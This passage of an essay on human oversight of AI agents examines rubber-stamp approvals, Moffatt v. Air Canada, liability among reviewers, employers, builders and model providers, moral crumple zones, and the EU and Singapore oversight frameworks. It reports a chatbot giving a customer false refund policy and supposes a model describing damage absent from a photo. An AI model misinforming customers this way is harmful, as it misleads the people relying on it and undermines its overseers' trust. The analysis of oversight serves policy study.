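| Time by type of case | Difficult cases took longer than simple ones | Staff can leave a page open |
| Overrides and written reasons | The reasons refer to facts in the file | Staff can paste a standard sentence |
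| What happened after an override | The reviewer's decision stood | There may be too few overrides to judge |
| Decisions made without seeing the recommendation | Reviewers reach the same results independently | Reviewers also disagree with one another |

The last record is the most useful. The bank could give two other employees the 60 refused applications without the agent's recommendation. If both would have lent to the same nine applicants, the original reviewer probably missed something. If they agreed with nearly all the refusals, the high acceptance rate would more likely reflect accurate recommendations by the agent.

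The bank could also stop presenting the half-hour as human review. It could treat the decisions as automated, establish that one of the three exceptions applies, and reserve the employee's time for people who contest a refusal. If six people did so each day, each would get five minutes instead of six seconds. But applicants who don't know they can object, or don't dare to, would get no human review.

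### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can be liable for what its software tells a customer even if nobody reviewed it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying but didn't get a refund.

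In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

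The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never supplied. The ruling also concerned a false statement rather than an action, and it depended on Moffatt having bought tickets because of that statement. If the shop's agent promised a $1,800 refund before the manager had decided, the customer might have to show a similar loss, such as having bought a new coffee machine because of the promise. The shop can avoid the problem by preventing the agent from announcing a refund until the manager has approved it.

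### Reviewer, employer, builder and model provider

Air Canada was the only company in that case. In an agent workflow, at least four parties may have contributed to a wrong payment:

| Party | What it controls | How it could cause a wrong $1,800 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One decision, within the time and information available | The manager ignores a photograph showing heavy use |
| Employer | Staffing, targets, approval limits and whether to use the agent | The shop expects 200 decisions an hour |
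| Workflow builder | What the approval page shows and what the software does with the answer | The software pays after a rejection |
| Model provider | The model's behaviour and its documentation | The model describes damage that isn't in the photograph |

A customer will normally claim against the shop, whatever the cause. The shop may then try to recover the money from a supplier, and its chances depend largely on the contract. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies, and neither makes the individual reviewer legally responsible for oversight.

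One company can have more than one of these roles. A bank that builds its own loan agent on another company's model is both provider and deployer of the loan system. Under Article 25 of the Act as passed in 2024, a bank that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can also become the provider. It would then have to meet the design requirements itself, rather than leave them to the company that sold it the agent.

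### Blame without control

Legal liability and blame don't always fall on the same party. For example, the employer may compensate the customer and then dismiss the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

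One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, who had been misled by a light in the control room. The light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, not that the valve had closed. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to handle a situation they had little practice with because of automation.

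These cases show how misplaced blame can arise, but not how often. Operators usually have some control. The loan reviewer could refuse to work at six seconds a case, or at least report the problem. But the approval record would make the reviewer easy to blame, because it would show the reviewer's name on every decision and probably not the name of whoever set the daily target. Amazon's description of its AWS outage as "user error" raises a similar concern, although the engineer there had unusually broad permissions.

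Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, makes a related criticism of the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. These policies typically let a government use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and sometimes override good advice. In his view, requiring supervision therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency and its supplier to front-line staff.

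Green would let governments keep human overseers, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency adopted the system. By this standard, Article 14 is incomplete, because overseers can be trained, authorised and aware of automation bias without anyone having measured whether they catch errors.

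Supporters of named responsibility can reply that anonymous oversight is worse. If no one person answers for a decision, everyone involved can assume that somebody else has checked it. A reviewer whose name is on the record has a reason to read the file and to demand more time or better information. Jasmin Lau, a Singapore minister, took this position in parliament in November 2026, saying that agents "cannot answer for us", so there must always be someone behind them who does (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

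Whether naming the responsible reviewer helps depends on why reviewers miss errors. Incentives can work if the cause is lack of effort, but not if the approval page omits the decisive fact or the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Incentives can also make reviewers defensive. For example, a loan reviewer might refuse every doubtful applicant because nobody traces a wrongly refused loan. A bank could test whether lack of effort is the cause by planting known errors and rewarding one group of reviewers for finding them. If that group did no better than the others, more personal responsibility would be unlikely to improve the reviews.

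The reply is more convincing when the named person controls the conditions of the work. In the loan workflow, that person would be the executive who chose the agent and set the target of 300 cases a day.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published more specific advice on both approval and responsibility. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework, first issued in January 2026, as a best-practice guide.

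| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with high-risk rules from December 2027 | Guidance that companies can use now |
| Coverage | Listed uses and regulated products | Any organisation that deploys agents |
| Approval before an action | Not generally required | Advised for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
| Checks on reviewers | Competence, training, authority and awareness of bias | Training, plus regular audits of how they decide |
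| Who has duties | Mainly providers and deployers | Leaders, product teams, security teams and users, with contracts for outside suppliers |

The shop's refund fits Singapore's framework better than the EU's. IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that should require approval. Taken literally, that would include a $20 refund, but the framework also describes setups where a person approves only payments above a set amount. If no reviewer can be reached, the software should deny the action by default.

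IMDA also advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. It treats low override rates and short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and can require a written justification before a reviewer approves or rejects a high-risk action.

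IMDA's advice on the approval page is less well supported. It recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, with useful extras such as the level of risk. But in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description approved far more unsafe requests than those who saw fuller information.

The framework's example from the accounting firm PwC comes close to meeting Elish's objection about responsibility. PwC's Singapore office uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. Employees check and approve the text, but a separate "use case owner" has to answer for how the office uses the agents and whether people oversee them properly. Another team builds and monitors the agents, and a fourth group advises on risk. If reviewers had only seconds to check each report, the owner would be at fault as well as the reviewers. The example describes how PwC assigns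 these duties but doesn't cover what happened after a mistake.

AsiaOne reports that Singapore's government is also building an internal registry of the agents its agencies use and the officers responsible for them, and may later consider a national one. Singapore's central bank is working with banks and AI companies on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep records for auditors. An applicant refused a loan could use a registry entry to find out whom to ask about it, but the officer could correct the decision only if the agency had also given them the power to overrule the agent.
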